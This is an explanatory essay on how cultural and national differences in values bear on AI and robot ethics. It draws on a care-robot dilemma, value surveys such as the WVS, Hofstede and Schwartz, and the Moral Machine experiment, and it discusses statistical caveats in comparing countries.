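# National and Cultural Differences in AI Ethics and Robot Law: How They Are Measured, Collected and Built into Models

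## The question and its terms

The study of national and cultural differences in AI ethics compares what people and governments in different countries want from robots and AI systems, and what their laws require. It draws on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science. It matters in practice because a company that sells one machine in many countries has to decide how the machine will behave in each.

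Suppose a company sells the same care robot in Japan, Ireland and Finland. The robot helps older people at home by fetching things, watching for falls and giving reminders. One user, a woman of 82 who lives alone and has a clear mind, refuses her evening tablets. The robot can accept her refusal, remind her again or message her daughter. Which should it do, and should it do the same in all three countries?

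Versions of this case have appeared in robot ethics for years. AZoRobotics reported that the philosopher Susan Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson programmed a small humanoid robot to weigh the risk of a missed dose against respect for the patient's autonomy. In Robohub's *Survey* (2016), Dieter Vanderelst and Jurgen Willems described Annie, an elderly woman at home who refuses her medicine, and asked readers how far a robot may intrude on her privacy and autonomy for the sake of her health. In the simulation in *Virtue Ethics For Ethically Tunable Robotic Assistants* (2024), a remote care worker reviews the robot's records several times a week. When the resident has not taken her medicine, the robot can report to the care worker at once, or remind the resident again and leave her free to choose.

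Wherever Annie lives, we can ask four questions about her robot: what people there think, what the government says, what the law requires and what the robot ought to do.

### Three senses of "a country's view"

Public opinion is what a country's people say, and there is some evidence of it for the care robot. For *Exploring Perceptions toward Home-Care Robots for Older People*, Suwa, Tsujimura and colleagues (2020) collected 1,004 questionnaires between November 2018 and February 2019 from people aged 65 or over, family carers and care professionals in Japan, Ireland and Finland. About nine in ten respondents in each country agreed that the user should decide whether to use such a robot. If the user can no longer decide, 93.7% of the Japanese respondents would leave the choice to relatives who know the user well, compared with 83.1% in Finland and 76.4% in Ireland. In all three countries,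 the five functions that respondents most wanted included telling relatives and support staff about an unexpected change in the older person.

That comes close to the case of the woman and her tablets but does not cover it. A clear-headed refusal is not obviously an "unexpected change", and a person who wants the robot to raise the alarm after a fall may not want it to report on her pills. It also matters who receives the message. Chiba University's *Survey shows broad openness among users* describes a later survey in which about 80% of users would share data such as vital signs and voice recordings with health professionals for research, but only 40–50% were comfortable sharing them with robotics companies. The three-country samples were also narrow. The Japanese respondents came from one prefecture and the Finnish ones from a largely rural region and an island, and Suwa and colleagues warn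 against treating the answers as representative of the countries.

A country's official position is what its government declares. Japan's health ministry openly supports care robots. It introduced a subsidy of 100,000 yen per device in 2015, raised it to 300,000 yen in 2018 and opened an office to promote them. Ireland had no government-wide coordination of AI and robotics in health or social care when Suwa and colleagues wrote. A government can pay for care robots without taking a position on whether they should report that someone refused to take a tablet. Advisory bodies sometimes address such questions more directly. The Austrian Bioethics Commission (2018) issued a statement on robots in the care of older people, with chapters on control versus autonomy and on privacy. The statement carries weight with the Austrian government but does not bind manufacturers.

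The law in force is what a country's courts would apply. Robot law here means the legal rules on making, using and being responsible for robots and AI systems, including both rules written for these machines and older rules that courts apply to them. In the case of the refused tablets, most of the relevant law consists of older rules. Suwa and colleagues cite Finland's 1992 act on the status and rights of patients, which protects self-determination, and Ireland's Assisted Decision-Making (Capacity) Act of 2015, which provides a legal framework for helping people make decisions. They also describe a duty under Japan's Civil Code for families to supervise relatives who cannot make decisions, including people with dementia. That duty would apply here only if the woman had lost the capacity to decide.

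A jurisdiction is a territory with its own binding law, which may be a country, a state within a country or a union of countries. Ireland and Finland each have their own law on patients and capacity, and both fall under the European Union's data protection regulation, which gives health data special protection. So the robot's maker has to consider three countries and at least four bodies of law.

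Public opinion, official position and law can differ within one country. Three quarters of the Irish respondents would let relatives decide for a user who cannot, while the Irish act of 2015 emphasizes helping the person decide for herself. The claim that "Ireland wants" the robot to behave in a certain way is therefore unclear unless the writer specifies which of the three is meant. Even if all three agreed, that would not settle whether they were right.

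### Values, norms and national culture

A value is a general standard by which people judge what is good or important, such as autonomy or respect for elders. A norm is a rule that a group expects its members to follow in a certain kind of situation, for instance that a nurse does not discuss a patient with her children unless the patient agrees. Values and norms can vary separately. Two families may care equally about respect for elders, but one shows it by keeping the mother's confidence and the other by making sure the eldest child knows everything. A survey of values would show no difference between these families, yet the robot would have to treat them differently.

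National culture means the values and norms that are more common in one country than in others. Researchers usually measure it as a country average, which hides disagreement within the country. In the three-country survey, 44.6% of the Japanese respondents agreed that a health professional should assess and decide whether a person uses a robot, against 61% in Finland and 74% in Ireland. The gap is large, but a robot that followed the majority in Japan would still go against nearly half of the people asked there. *Bridging East-West Differences in Ethics Guidance for AI and Robotics* (Jecker and Nakazawa, 2022) likewise uses "Japanese" and "Western" for traits widely found in those regions, without claiming that all people there, or only people there, have them. The 2016 article on Robohub suggested that if answers about Annie varied widely, robots might need substantial tuning by the user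 before deployment. On that view, a robot would need to be fitted to the household, and the country would give at best a first guess at the right settings.

A gap between countries can also be weak evidence of a cultural difference. Suwa and colleagues take the high Japanese figure for decisions by relatives as a sign that self-determination has not permeated Japanese society. But the question concerned users who cannot decide for themselves, so the answers are little evidence of how far respondents respect the choices of users who can. The Japanese respondents were also the least inclined to let usefulness to family members decide the matter (66.9%, against roughly 80% in the other two countries), which is hard to reconcile with the idea that families overrule individuals.

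Some gaps between countries may have little to do with values. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) compares caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile. Those in Mexico and Chile rated care robots well on most measures but reported lower intentions to use them, which may reflect doubt about whether local health systems could put the robots into use. Such doubt concerns hospitals and budgets, so changing a robot's moral settings would not remove it.

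Comparing countries also requires that a question measure the same thing in each of them. In *Developing a model to explain users' ethical perceptions*, Ide, Suwa and colleagues (2023) reanalysed the data from Japan, Ireland and Finland to test whether answers about personal data and research fall into the same four groups in each country. They concluded that one model can serve all three, although it fitted the Finnish answers relatively well and the Irish answers poorly. Given the poor Irish fit, the same score may not express quite the same attitude in Ireland as in Finland. They also note that earlier studies conflict on whether Europe and Japan differ much.

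### Relativism and the rule "follow local values"

Even if better surveys showed beyond doubt that most people in Japan want the daughter to know and most people in Ireland do not, that would not by itself settle what the robot should do. Getting from a difference in opinion to an instruction for a machine takes several steps, and each step needs its own argument.

Descriptive relativism is the factual claim that societies differ in their basic moral judgements. If Japanese respondents favour telling the daughter because she will have to nurse her mother, and Irish respondents would say the same about a daughter in that position, the difference is not basic, because the two groups share a moral standard and differ about circumstances. Metaethical relativism is the claim that moral judgements are true or false only relative to a society or standpoint. On this view, "the robot should tell the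 daughter" could be true in Osaka and false in Cork. The rule "follow local values" is practical advice to make the machine behave as people where it is used think right.

Descriptive relativism does not entail metaethical relativism, because societies can disagree about morality while some of them are mistaken, just as they have disagreed about the causes of disease. If moral judgements hold only relative to a society, then so does a manufacturer's duty to follow local values, and a society's standards may include no such duty.

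The rule does not depend on relativism. A manufacturer might believe that there is one correct answer about the tablets and still defer to local values because it respects its customers, doubts its own judgement or wants to sell more robots. Philosophers dispute both metaethical relativism and the rule. The rule is also incomplete until somebody specifies whether "local values" means opinion, official position or law, and what to do when these conflict.

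### From robot ethics to language models

In the 2000s, philosophers did most of the work of comparing countries. The European project ETHICBOTS ran from 2005 to 2008, and the University of Tsukuba in Japan held a workshop on the ethics of robots in September 2009. Rafael Capurro, a philosopher of information who took part in both, described that period to Weng (2017) in *Quest for Roboethics*. He and his Japanese colleague Makoto Nakada had traced the difference between Eastern and Western ideas of robots to Descartes's separation of the mind from the outside world, which is not the starting point of Buddhism or Taoism. Capurro thought some global standards for robots might be possible, but that "a translation process is necessary" where social expectations differ.

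Jecker and Nakazawa continue this line of work with material from history and popular culture. The word "robot" comes from Karel Čapek's 1921 play *R.U.R.*, in which robots set out to exterminate humanity, while people in post-war Japan grew up with Mighty Atom, a friendly android boy who first appeared in 1951. Jecker and Nakazawa also draw on a 2019 review of 84 AI ethics documents. Most of the documents endorsed transparency, fairness, avoiding harm, responsibility and privacy, while fewer mentioned more hopeful values such as solidarity and sustainability. Jecker and Nakazawa take this as a sign that Western caution dominates international guidance. The count of documents is solid enough, but the link between caution and "the West" rests largely on films, fiction and religious tradition, which are weak evidence of what Europeans or Japanese people now want from a household robot. The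 traditions were not separate either, since Mighty Atom's creator knew *R.U.R.* and the German film *Metropolis* and created a gentler robot in response.

In the 2010s, self-driving cars led psychologists and computer scientists to survey large groups of people about whom a car should spare in an unavoidable crash. The Moral Machine, an online experiment, put such choices to people around the world. Answers from many countries raised the question of whether a car should follow different moral rules after it crosses a border.

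Language models, AI systems that produce text, came later, and people in most countries now use them for advice, schoolwork and company. One model usually serves both a teenager in Lagos and a widower in Turku. Nobody can write rules for every question they might type, whereas a car maker can at least imagine a list of rules for crashes. A care robot that talks to its user through a language model has this problem as well as the older ones.

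### What "encoding" can mean

People speak of encoding a country's values in a machine, and they may have any of four things in mind.

The simplest method is a written rule. The robot's software could instruct it to remind the user once more after a refusal, record the refusal, and contact relatives only if the user agreed beforehand. The company can ship a different rule to each country, and an inspector can read it. But a rule cannot cover everything. Capurro told Weng that nobody can foresee every situation, so whoever sets a rule has selected some situations and left out others. He added that any dilemma the machine then runs into belongs to the people who set the rule.

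Developers can also encode a country's norms through training data. They collect examples from that country, such as conversations between Finnish nurses and patients, and adjust the model until it behaves similarly. The model can then handle situations that no written rule covers. But the norm isn't written anywhere in the software, so an inspector has to infer it from the model's behaviour.

A prompt is text that the model receives while in use. It might state that the user lives in Finland and that the assistant should respect Finnish norms. A prompt is easy to change, but it can draw only on what the model has already learned about Finland, which may be a stereotype.

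The most expensive option is a separate national model, which a government or company trains or retrains for one country. This gives the builders more control over the text and examples, but they must still choose whose values within the country to use.

The options suit different senses of "a country's view". A statute is already a text, and programmers can turn parts of it into rules. People's opinions differ. If 76% would let the family decide and the rest would not, somebody must still choose whether the robot follows the majority, asks each user or does something in between.

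A language model has values of a sort even when nobody has tried to encode any. Its default values are those its answers express when no country, role or viewpoint has been specified. They come from two stages of training. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, much of it in English, and its predictions come to reflect the moral judgements common in that writing. In the later stage, people compare pairs of answers and mark the better one, usually under written guidelines from the developer. The developer trains a second model to predict these choices by scoring each answer. Under a standard formula, the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(a−b)), where a and b are the two scores. The developer then adjusts the language model to produce higher-scoring answers. Suppose that 60 of 100 raters want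 the robot to tell the daughter. The scores settle about 0.4 apart, and further training pushes the model towards telling her, so the view of the other 40 can all but disappear from its answers. The raters may also live in a different country from the woman with the tablets.

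## Surveys of values in general: how far countries differ

Whether it matters where a model's raters live depends on how much people differ between countries. Social scientists have measured this since the 1960s with questionnaires about religion, work, family and what people want from life. Few of the questions are about machines, but they cover values relevant to the refused tablets, such as independence, obedience and care for relatives.

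### The World Values Survey and its map

The World Values Survey (WVS) began in 1981. In each round, teams in dozens of countries interview representative samples of adults. The sixth round covered 60 countries, with an average of 1,438 respondents each. Interviewers ask, among other things, how important God is in the respondent's life, whether most people can be trusted and whether abortion is ever justifiable. Researchers now ask language models many of the same questions.

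Ronald Inglehart, the political scientist who led the survey for decades, and his colleague Christian Welzel condensed the answers into a map with two axes. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. A country sits low if its people say God is important in their lives, want children to learn obedience and faith more than independence and determination, reject abortion, take pride in their nation and favour more respect for authority. The horizontal axis runs from survival to self-expression values. A country sits to the right if its people value having a say above economic and physical security, say they are happy, accept homosexuality, sign petitions and trust others.

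To place a country on the map, analysts average its people's answers to each of the ten questions. They then run a factor analysis, a procedure that finds which averages rise and fall together from country to country and gives each question a weight on each axis. The weighted sums of a country's averages are its two coordinates, with zero as the mean of all countries. The two axes capture more than 70% of the variance between countries on the ten questions. Because the factor analysis uses only country averages, this figure doesn't measure how much people within a country differ. Researchers disagree about whether the map needs two axes, and Inglehart himself later found that a single factor could capture most of the variation between countries.

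According to the World Values Survey, countries have kept much the same positions relative to one another since the early 1980s, while populations that grew richer and better educated have become more secular and placed more value on self-expression. The organisation describes humanity as being in the middle of an "emancipatory moral progression", which adds to the finding a judgement that the change is for the better. The trend is also less uniform than the phrase suggests. In *Worldwide divergence of values* (2024), Joshua Jackson and Danila Medvedev found that countries had grown further apart on tolerance and self-expression, with rich Western countries moving away from the rest even as neighbouring countries became more alike.

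### Hofstede's dimensions and Schwartz's values

Between 1967 and 1973 the computer company IBM surveyed its own staff about their work. Geert Hofstede, a Dutch psychologist at the company, compared the answers from 40 countries and later extended the comparison to 50 countries and three regions. The employees did similar jobs for the same firm, so he took the remaining differences to be national. He described them with four dimensions: power distance (how far people accept that power is unequal), individualism, masculinity and uncertainty avoidance. He later added long-term orientation and indulgence. *The maps of the 6-D Model of National Culture*, published by the consultancy The Culture Factor, updates the original figures and gives scores from 0 to 100 for all six dimensions.

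Hofstede's original formula for power distance was 135 − 25a + b − c. Here a is the average answer, from 1 (very frequently) to 5 (very seldom), to a question about how often employees are afraid to disagree with their managers; b is the percentage of staff who see their boss as autocratic or paternalistic; and c is the percentage who would prefer a boss who consults them. With a = 3, b = 50 and c = 40, a country scores 70. An individual can't have a score, because b and c are percentages of a group, so a high score for Japan would not be evidence that a particular patient there defers to her doctor.

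Shalom Schwartz, an Israeli psychologist, began with the values of individuals. In *Are There Universal Aspects in the Structure and Contents of Human Values?* (Schwartz, 1994), he distinguished ten types of value by their underlying goals: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism (concern for the welfare of everyone). He arranged them in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting values on opposite sides, so people who value power highly tend to value universalism less. He tested the theory on 97 samples from 44 countries.

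One common version of Schwartz's questionnaire contains 21 short portraits, such as a person who wants to be rich and own expensive things. Respondents rate how much each person is like them on a six-point scale. GESIS, a German social science institute, recommends centring the ratings, which means subtracting each respondent's average across all the portraits. Suppose Aino averages 5 and gives self-direction 5.5, while Brendan averages 3.5 and gives it 4.5. Aino's centred score is 0.5 and Brendan's is 1, so Brendan counts as valuing self-direction more, although his raw rating is lower. Centred scores measure priorities, so they cannot distinguish a person who cares strongly about everything from one who cares little about anything.

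### From a gap between averages to two people

Readers may learn little about individual Finns or Japanese people from country scores, even if the scores lead them to imagine a typical person from each country. In a hypothetical survey, adults in two equally large countries rate how important it is that old people decide for themselves. The averages are 7 and 6, with a standard deviation of 2 points in each country. The countries therefore differ by half a standard deviation (d = 0.5), which psychologists conventionally call a medium effect.

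If the answers follow a normal curve in both countries, d determines the rest. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard normal curve that lies below z.

- The two curves overlap by 2Φ(−d/2), which is 2Φ(−0.25), or about 80%.
- A random person from the higher country outscores a random person from the lower one with probability Φ(d/√2), or about 64%.
- Each country's average lies d/2 from the joint average. If the variance within each country is 1, the variance between them is d²/4 = 0.0625, and the country's share of the total is 0.0625/1.0625, or about 6%.

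The same formulas give these values for other gaps:

| Gap (d) | Overlap | Higher country's person scores higher | Variance that country accounts for |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 92% | 56% | 1% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 64% | 6% |
| 0.8 | 69% | 71% | 14% |
| 1.6 | 42% | 87% | 39% |

If two countries' averages differ by 0.5 standard deviations, a robot maker who knows only a customer's country, and guesses from it whether she is above or below the joint average, will be right about 60% of the time, slightly better than the 50% expected by chance. But a modest gap between averages can matter a great deal at the extremes. People more than two standard deviations above the lower country's average, who might refuse any monitoring, make up about 2% of the lower country and nearly 7% of the higher one. A firm that had to provide for them would find them about three times as common in the higher country.

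In *A New Way to Look at the Data*, Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018) found that Yemenis trusted science more than Americans did, by 0.51 standard deviations, but that the two sets of answers overlapped by 80%. The widest gap in trust, 1.6 standard deviations, was between India and Libya, yet average trust in both countries was above the midpoint of the scale.

### How much of the variation lies between countries

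The 6% in the example is an intraclass correlation, which is the variance between groups divided by the total variance. *Progressing Discourse From "How Much a Human's Life is Cultural?"* (Palikot, Haas and Kryś, 2025) reports it for 243 questions from the seventh round of the WVS, answered by 87,882 people in 59 countries. Country accounted for about 31% of the variance in views on sexuality and 26% in views on religion. The share was about 17% for corruption and for migration, 11% for trust and 9% for views of science and technology. It was below half for every question.

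These shares depend on which countries are in the sample. When Palikot and colleagues added European data, bringing the total to 88 countries, the results for individual questions correlated only 0.60 with the earlier ones. A sample with many Western European countries is a poor test of how much people worldwide disagree about religion.

On basic values the differences are smaller. In *Whence differences in value priorities?*, Fischer and Schwartz (2011) analysed the Schwartz Value Survey of students and teachers in 67 countries, representative samples from 19 European countries who rated portraits, and the WVS in 62 countries. They found more consensus than disagreement in all three data sets and concluded that strong claims that culture determines values are false. Only conformity fit the idea of culture as a shared system of meaning, with people agreeing within countries and differing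 between them. Some single items were exceptions, such as "devout", which is as much about religion as about values. About a quarter of the variation in its ratings was between countries.

Conformity stands out, which matters for the tablets because it covers obedience and respect for parents. Saucier and colleagues (2014) surveyed people in 30 countries, most of them students, on nearly 50 variables. The largest differences concerned religion, everyday rules of behaviour, family roles and living arrangements, and ethnonationalism, while the values that cross-cultural psychologists usually study differed less. Palikot and colleagues found that the importance people give to family hardly varies between countries. The two results fit together if people everywhere value family but disagree about who should do what in it. Whether a daughter has a right to know about her mother's tablets is a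 question about family roles.

People's values differ more by country than by most other groupings. Hanel and colleagues compared every pair of 60 countries on 22 measures from the sixth round of the World Values Survey, and did the same for groups defined by other characteristics. The average overlap was 84% between countries, about 90% between religious denominations, and 96% or 97% between groups defined by income, education, age or gender. Groups were more different than similar in only 274 of the 41,821 comparisons, all of them between countries. On sexual and personal morality, the least similar pair of countries overlapped by only 6%. On a ten-point scale of how justifiable people find such behaviour, Pakistan averaged 1.6 and the Netherlands 6.7, near the lowest and highest country averages.

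Some researchers using Hofstede's dimensions have reached the opposite view. About 80% of the variation on those dimensions lies within countries, and they suggest that it may make more sense to speak of the cultures of professions and social classes. The two views may conflict partly because Hanel and colleagues had respondents rate their income relative to others in their own country. A well-off Rwandan and a well-off Swede therefore fell into the same group, and any effect of absolute wealth would show up as a difference between countries.

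Some of the variation within countries is fluctuation in people's answers rather than lasting disagreement. *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* followed 10,860 people over eleven years. Only 45% to 59% of the variance in their value scores came from stable differences between people. The rest came from changes within the same person between surveys, including measurement error. If this held everywhere, about half of the 94% within-country variance in the worked example would be fluctuation, and country would account for about 11% of the stable variance rather than 6%, which is still a small share.

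### Can the averages be compared?

All these figures are comparable only if a question measures the same thing in each country, a condition called measurement invariance. Statisticians model a respondent's answer as x = τ + λη + ε, where η is how strongly the person holds the value, λ is how much the answer changes when η changes by one unit, τ is the average answer of people whose η is zero, and ε is noise. If λ is the same in two countries, researchers can compare how the value relates to age or income in each. To compare the countries' averages, they also need τ to be the same.

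Translation can break that condition. If a translator chooses a milder word for "obedience" and τ rises by half a point in one country, so does the country's average, although nobody there values obedience more than before. If the standard deviation is 1, this slip alone produces the whole gap in the worked example. Some questions have no good translation because the difficulty lies in the concept. A devout Buddhist may truthfully answer that God is not important in her life, and her answer will move her country towards the secular end of the map.

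José Alemán and Dwayne Woods tested the main WVS value measures in 2016 and found them comparable only within a small group of rich democracies. Welzel and Inglehart replied that the test is too strict for country averages, and that it matters more whether the averages predict what they should in theory, such as how democratic a country is. Their reply is somewhat persuasive for research that tries to explain differences between countries, but much less so for using a country's score to describe what its people value, because a score can predict democracy well and still misstate how much people value obedience.

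Response styles are a further problem, because some people agree with almost anything and others avoid the ends of a scale. Strack and Dobewall analysed European Social Survey data from 33 countries and separated the tendency to agree from the two main axes of Schwartz's circle. The structure that Schwartz regarded as universal was much weaker in some countries, particularly less developed ones, than in others. Respondents may also compare themselves with their neighbours. A woman who is independent by Irish standards might rate herself as average if she lives in a very independent town. Fischer and Schwartz ruled out both response styles and this reference-group effect as explanations for the consensus they found.

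### The nation as the unit

Brendan McSweeney, a management scholar, published the best-known attack on Hofstede in 2002. Some of the IBM samples were very small. The first survey in Pakistan covered 37 employees and the second 70, while the only survey in Singapore covered 58. McSweeney objected even more to the inference from IBM employees to whole nations. Hofstede had assumed that employees shared one company culture and one occupational culture, so any remaining differences must be national. But a salesman for an American computer firm in 1970 was probably less typical of his compatriots in Karachi than in Stockholm. If so, the comparison mixes differences between countries with differences in whom IBM hired.

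Hofstede answered in the same year that he needed matched samples to compare countries, not typical citizens, and that IBM supplied such samples unusually well. He granted that nations are imperfect units but said they are usually the only ones with available data. He also pointed to many other studies whose results correlated with his scores. These correlations are good evidence that the scores track some real difference between countries, but weaker evidence that the difference is cultural, since Hofstede himself found that individualism rises steeply with national wealth.

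In *On "Nationology"*, a more recent defence, Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) argue that culture is by definition collective, so differences between individuals are the wrong thing to study, and that averaging removes the noise in individual answers. According to the World Values Survey's summary of the paper, when researchers average people's answers by town or region, differences between nations account for most of the variation, and ethnic, linguistic and religious groups add a negligible amount.

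Country can explain only 6% of the variation between individuals but most of the variation between town averages, because averaging evens out individual differences. Suppose that the variance of a value is 6 between countries and 94 within them, and that towns in the same country do not differ. If we average the answers of 100 people in each town, the variance within countries falls to 94/100 = 0.94, while the variance between them stays at 6. Country then accounts for 6/6.94, or about 86%, of the variance between town averages. A planner can therefore predict the average view in Turku well by knowing that Turku is in Finland, but for a robot that deals with one resident in a Turku flat, the 6% figure is the relevant one.

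Witte, Stanciu and Boehnke (2020) object to averaging, arguing that an average individual's values are a poor measure of how compatible people's values are within a culture. They propose using the whole distribution instead. For example, a country where everyone values tradition moderately can have the same average as one split between people who value it highly and people who care little about it. A robot set to that average might suit most homes in the first country but few in the second.

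### Evidence for shared morality

Agreement across countries shows most clearly in how people rank their values. Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, compared representative or nearly representative samples from 13 nations with schoolteachers in 56 and college students in 54. Benevolence, self-direction and universalism consistently ranked highest, and power, tradition and stimulation lowest. In 83% of the samples, the ranking correlated at least 0.80 with the worldwide one. People who share this ranking can still disagree about particular cases, because self-direction favours accepting the refusal of the tablets, benevolence may favour telling the daughter, and both values rank near the top.

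People might also agree on a value but mean different things by it. *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation* examined the examples people spontaneously gave of each value. In most cases the examples varied more within countries than between them, and participants could usually match examples from another country to the right value.

In *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (2019), Oliver Scott Curry, Daniel Mullins and Harvey Whitehouse looked for shared norms in anthropologists' written reports on 60 societies. An ethnographic archive had chosen these societies to be diverse and largely independent of one another. The researchers started from the theory that morality is a set of solutions to problems of cooperation, and derived seven kinds of behaviour from it: helping relatives, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, deferring to superiors, dividing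 disputed goods fairly and respecting property. They then searched the reports for passages about these behaviours and coded whether each society considered them good or bad. The judgement was favourable in 961 of 962 cases. The exception came from Chuuk, an island group in Micronesia, where an ethnographer reported that people admired open theft as a show of dominance.

The result is strong evidence against the idea that a society might regard courage or loyalty to kin as vices. It is weaker evidence that every society has all seven norms, because the researchers found most of the seven in most of the societies, and the reports did not mention the rest. Outsiders wrote most of the reports, many of them decades ago about small communities, so they are a poor guide to what people in Japan or Ireland think today. Because the search started from cooperation, it left out much of sexual and religious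 morality, where the value surveys find the widest differences between countries.

Curry and colleagues also recorded only whether people approved of a behaviour, not how much weight they gave it against another. Their list includes both deferring to elders and helping relatives. A robot that accepts the old woman's refusal follows the first norm, and one that messages her daughter arguably follows the second, so two societies could approve of both norms and still want the robot to act differently. To find out which norm people put first, researchers have to make them choose, as in experiments with sacrificial dilemmas.

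## Experiments with moral dilemmas in many countries

The Moral Machine is a website on which people decide whom a self-driving car should kill after its brakes fail. A team led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology opened it in June 2016 and later translated it from English into nine other languages. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. Some later accounts give a figure of 4 million people. Collecting representative samples on that scale would have been nearly impossible, so the team built a game that players would share with their friends.

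### How the dilemmas work

Each dilemma consists of two pictures. In one example, if the car stays on course, it kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal. If it swerves, it kills the man, woman and boy riding in it. The player clicks on the outcome he or she prefers, and the website has no button for "no preference".

A session has 13 dilemmas, one of which is completely random. The other twelve test six attributes, with two dilemmas for each. The attributes are species (humans or pets), number of lives (more or fewer), age (young or old), sex (female or male), fitness (fit or large) and social status (high or low). In an age dilemma, the program pairs every character in one group with an older character of the same sex in the other, so the groups differ only in age. In a dilemma about numbers, one group is a copy of the other with extra characters added.

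Three more attributes vary at random: which group dies if the car stays on course, whether one group is inside the car, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. That makes nine attributes and about 26 million possible dilemmas, so a player will almost never see the same one twice.

Randomness allows the researchers to measure each attribute separately. Their measure is the average marginal component effect (AMCE), the average change in the chance that an option is chosen when one of its features changes and the others vary at random. For age, with t standing for a combination of the other features and p(t) for how often it occurs, the formula is:

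AMCE = Σ p(t) × [P(spared | young, t) − P(spared | old, t)]

Imagine 400 age dilemmas in which only the position of the groups varies. The old group is in the car's path in 200 of them and the young group in the other 200. Players spare the young in 155 of the first 200 and in 143 of the second. The groups then survive this often:

| | In the car's path | Out of the car's path |
|---|---|---|
| Young group | 71.5% | 77.5% |
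| Old group | 22.5% | 28.5% |

Being young rather than old raises a group's chance of survival by 49 percentage points, whether or not the group is in the car's path, so the AMCE for age is 0.49. Being out of the car's path raises the chance by 6 points for either age group, so the AMCE for staying on course is 0.06. I invented these counts to match the worldwide results.

Because the young always face the old in these dilemmas, an AMCE of 0.49 means that players spared the young in 74.5% of their choices. The figure depends on the design as well as on the players. If the program had also set young groups against equally young ones, players could not have chosen by age in those dilemmas. Awad and colleagues expect that giving equal weight to dilemmas with matched groups would halve the AMCEs for age, sex, fitness, status and species.

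### What players chose

The three strongest preferences worldwide were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Players also preferred, less strongly, to spare people crossing legally, people of high status, the fit and women. They only slightly favoured pedestrians over passengers and staying on course over swerving, and Awad and colleagues consider these two preferences too weak to matter much for policy. Among single characters, players spared a baby in a pushchair most often, and they spared a criminal less often than a dog.

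Nearly half a million players also answered questions about their age, sex, education, income, politics and religion. None of these characteristics reversed a preference. For example, both men and women favoured female characters, though women did so more strongly.

### Three clusters and a misleading map

The team calculated nine AMCEs for each of the 130 countries with at least 100 players. It converted these to standard scores, which show how many standard deviations a country is from the average of all countries. A program then merged the most similar countries into groups, and the most similar groups into larger ones, until three clusters remained.

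The Western cluster contains North America and much of Europe. The Eastern cluster includes Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan and Saudi Arabia, and its players had a weaker preference for the young. The Southern cluster combines Latin America with France and some French-influenced territories. Its players more strongly favoured women, the young, the fit and people of high status, and had a weaker preference for humans over pets.

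These clusters only loosely resemble the cultural regions on the Inglehart–Welzel map. When the team divided the countries into nine clusters and matched each with one of nine cultural regions, about 54% of the countries fell into the matching region. That is far better than random grouping would achieve, but the clusters still grouped Vietnam with the United States and Britain, and France with Morocco and Mongolia.

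Standard scores also give every attribute the same influence on the clusters, however little countries differ on it. The charts in the paper's supplement show roughly how far the raw AMCEs vary:

| Players' preference | AMCE across countries | Share of choices |
|---|---|---|
| Humans over pets | 0.3 to 0.7 | 65% to 85% |
| More lives over fewer | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% |
| Young over old | 0.4 to 0.6 | 70% to 80% |
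| High status over low | 0.2 to 0.5 | 60% to 75% |
| Staying on course | 0 to 0.09 | 50% to 55% |

The public results map on the Moral Machine website is a reasonable guide to how countries rank, but it hides this similarity. It plots a country's nine preferences against a grey world average and doesn't show the raw AMCEs. Each scale appears to run from 0 for the country with the weakest preference to 1 for the country with the strongest, as in the formula (x − min)/(max − min). With a range of 0.4 to 0.6, a country with an AMCE of 0.42 for age scores 0.1 and one with 0.58 scores 0.9. The first country looks almost indifferent to age, yet its players spare the young in 71% of their choices, compared with 79% in the second.

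Chance also affects the ranks. If 100 players from a country each finish one session, they answer about 200 age dilemmas, which gives the country's AMCE a margin of error of about ±0.12. The countries with the weakest and strongest preferences differ by only about 0.2, so some countries with few players may be at the ends of the scale by chance.

On the main questions, the average player in every country leaned the same way, but the strength of that preference varied. In a news report for *Nature*, *Self-driving car dilemmas reveal that moral choices are not universal*, Maxmen emphasised that many of the principles vary by country.

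### Links with wealth, law and inequality

Awad and colleagues then looked for country characteristics that correlate with these differences. Players in countries that score high on Hofstede's individualism scale more strongly favoured humans, larger groups and the young, with correlations between 0.43 and 0.50. The team suggests that collectivist cultures emphasise respect for older people more. That is plausible, but individualism also rises with national wealth, so the correlation cannot show that respect for elders is the cause.

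Players in countries with a stronger rule of law showed a stronger preference for people who cross legally over jaywalkers. An increase of one standard deviation in the World Bank's rule-of-law score was associated with a 3.4-percentage-point increase in this preference. The team's explanation is that people who grow up with weak institutions see more rule-breaking and less punishment for it.

In countries with more economic inequality, players more strongly favoured executives over homeless people. Living with inequality may have shaped their preferences. But Awad and colleagues also point out that rich people are probably overrepresented among the players, especially in unequal countries. If so, the correlation partly reflects who had the time and equipment to play.

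The team also compared each country's distance from the United States on the Moral Machine with its cultural distance from the United States in the World Values Survey, and found a correlation of 0.49. In a regression on 65 countries, cultural and geographical distance together accounted for 18% of the variation. The correlation is good evidence that the game measures something real about countries, but a country's survey answers alone are a poor predictor of its Moral Machine results.

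### The trolley problem in 42 and 45 countries

The website also offered three older dilemmas, all versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway vehicle is about to kill five workers on a railway track. In Switch, a man can divert it to a side track, where it will kill one worker. In Loop, he can divert it to a track where one worker's body will stop it before it reaches the five. In Footbridge, he can push a large man in front of it.

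Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed answers from 70,000 people, with at least 200 in each country. On average across countries, 81% would sacrifice one person in Switch, 72% in Loop and 51% in Footbridge. The order was the same in all 42 countries, so the team thinks it comes from basic mental processes that people share rather than from local norms.

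Overall willingness to sacrifice someone varied much more. Americans were far more willing than Chinese or Japanese participants, as earlier studies had found. But the United States is near the top of the Western countries, while China and Japan are near the bottom of the Asian ones, so studies that compared only these countries probably exaggerated the gap between East and West.

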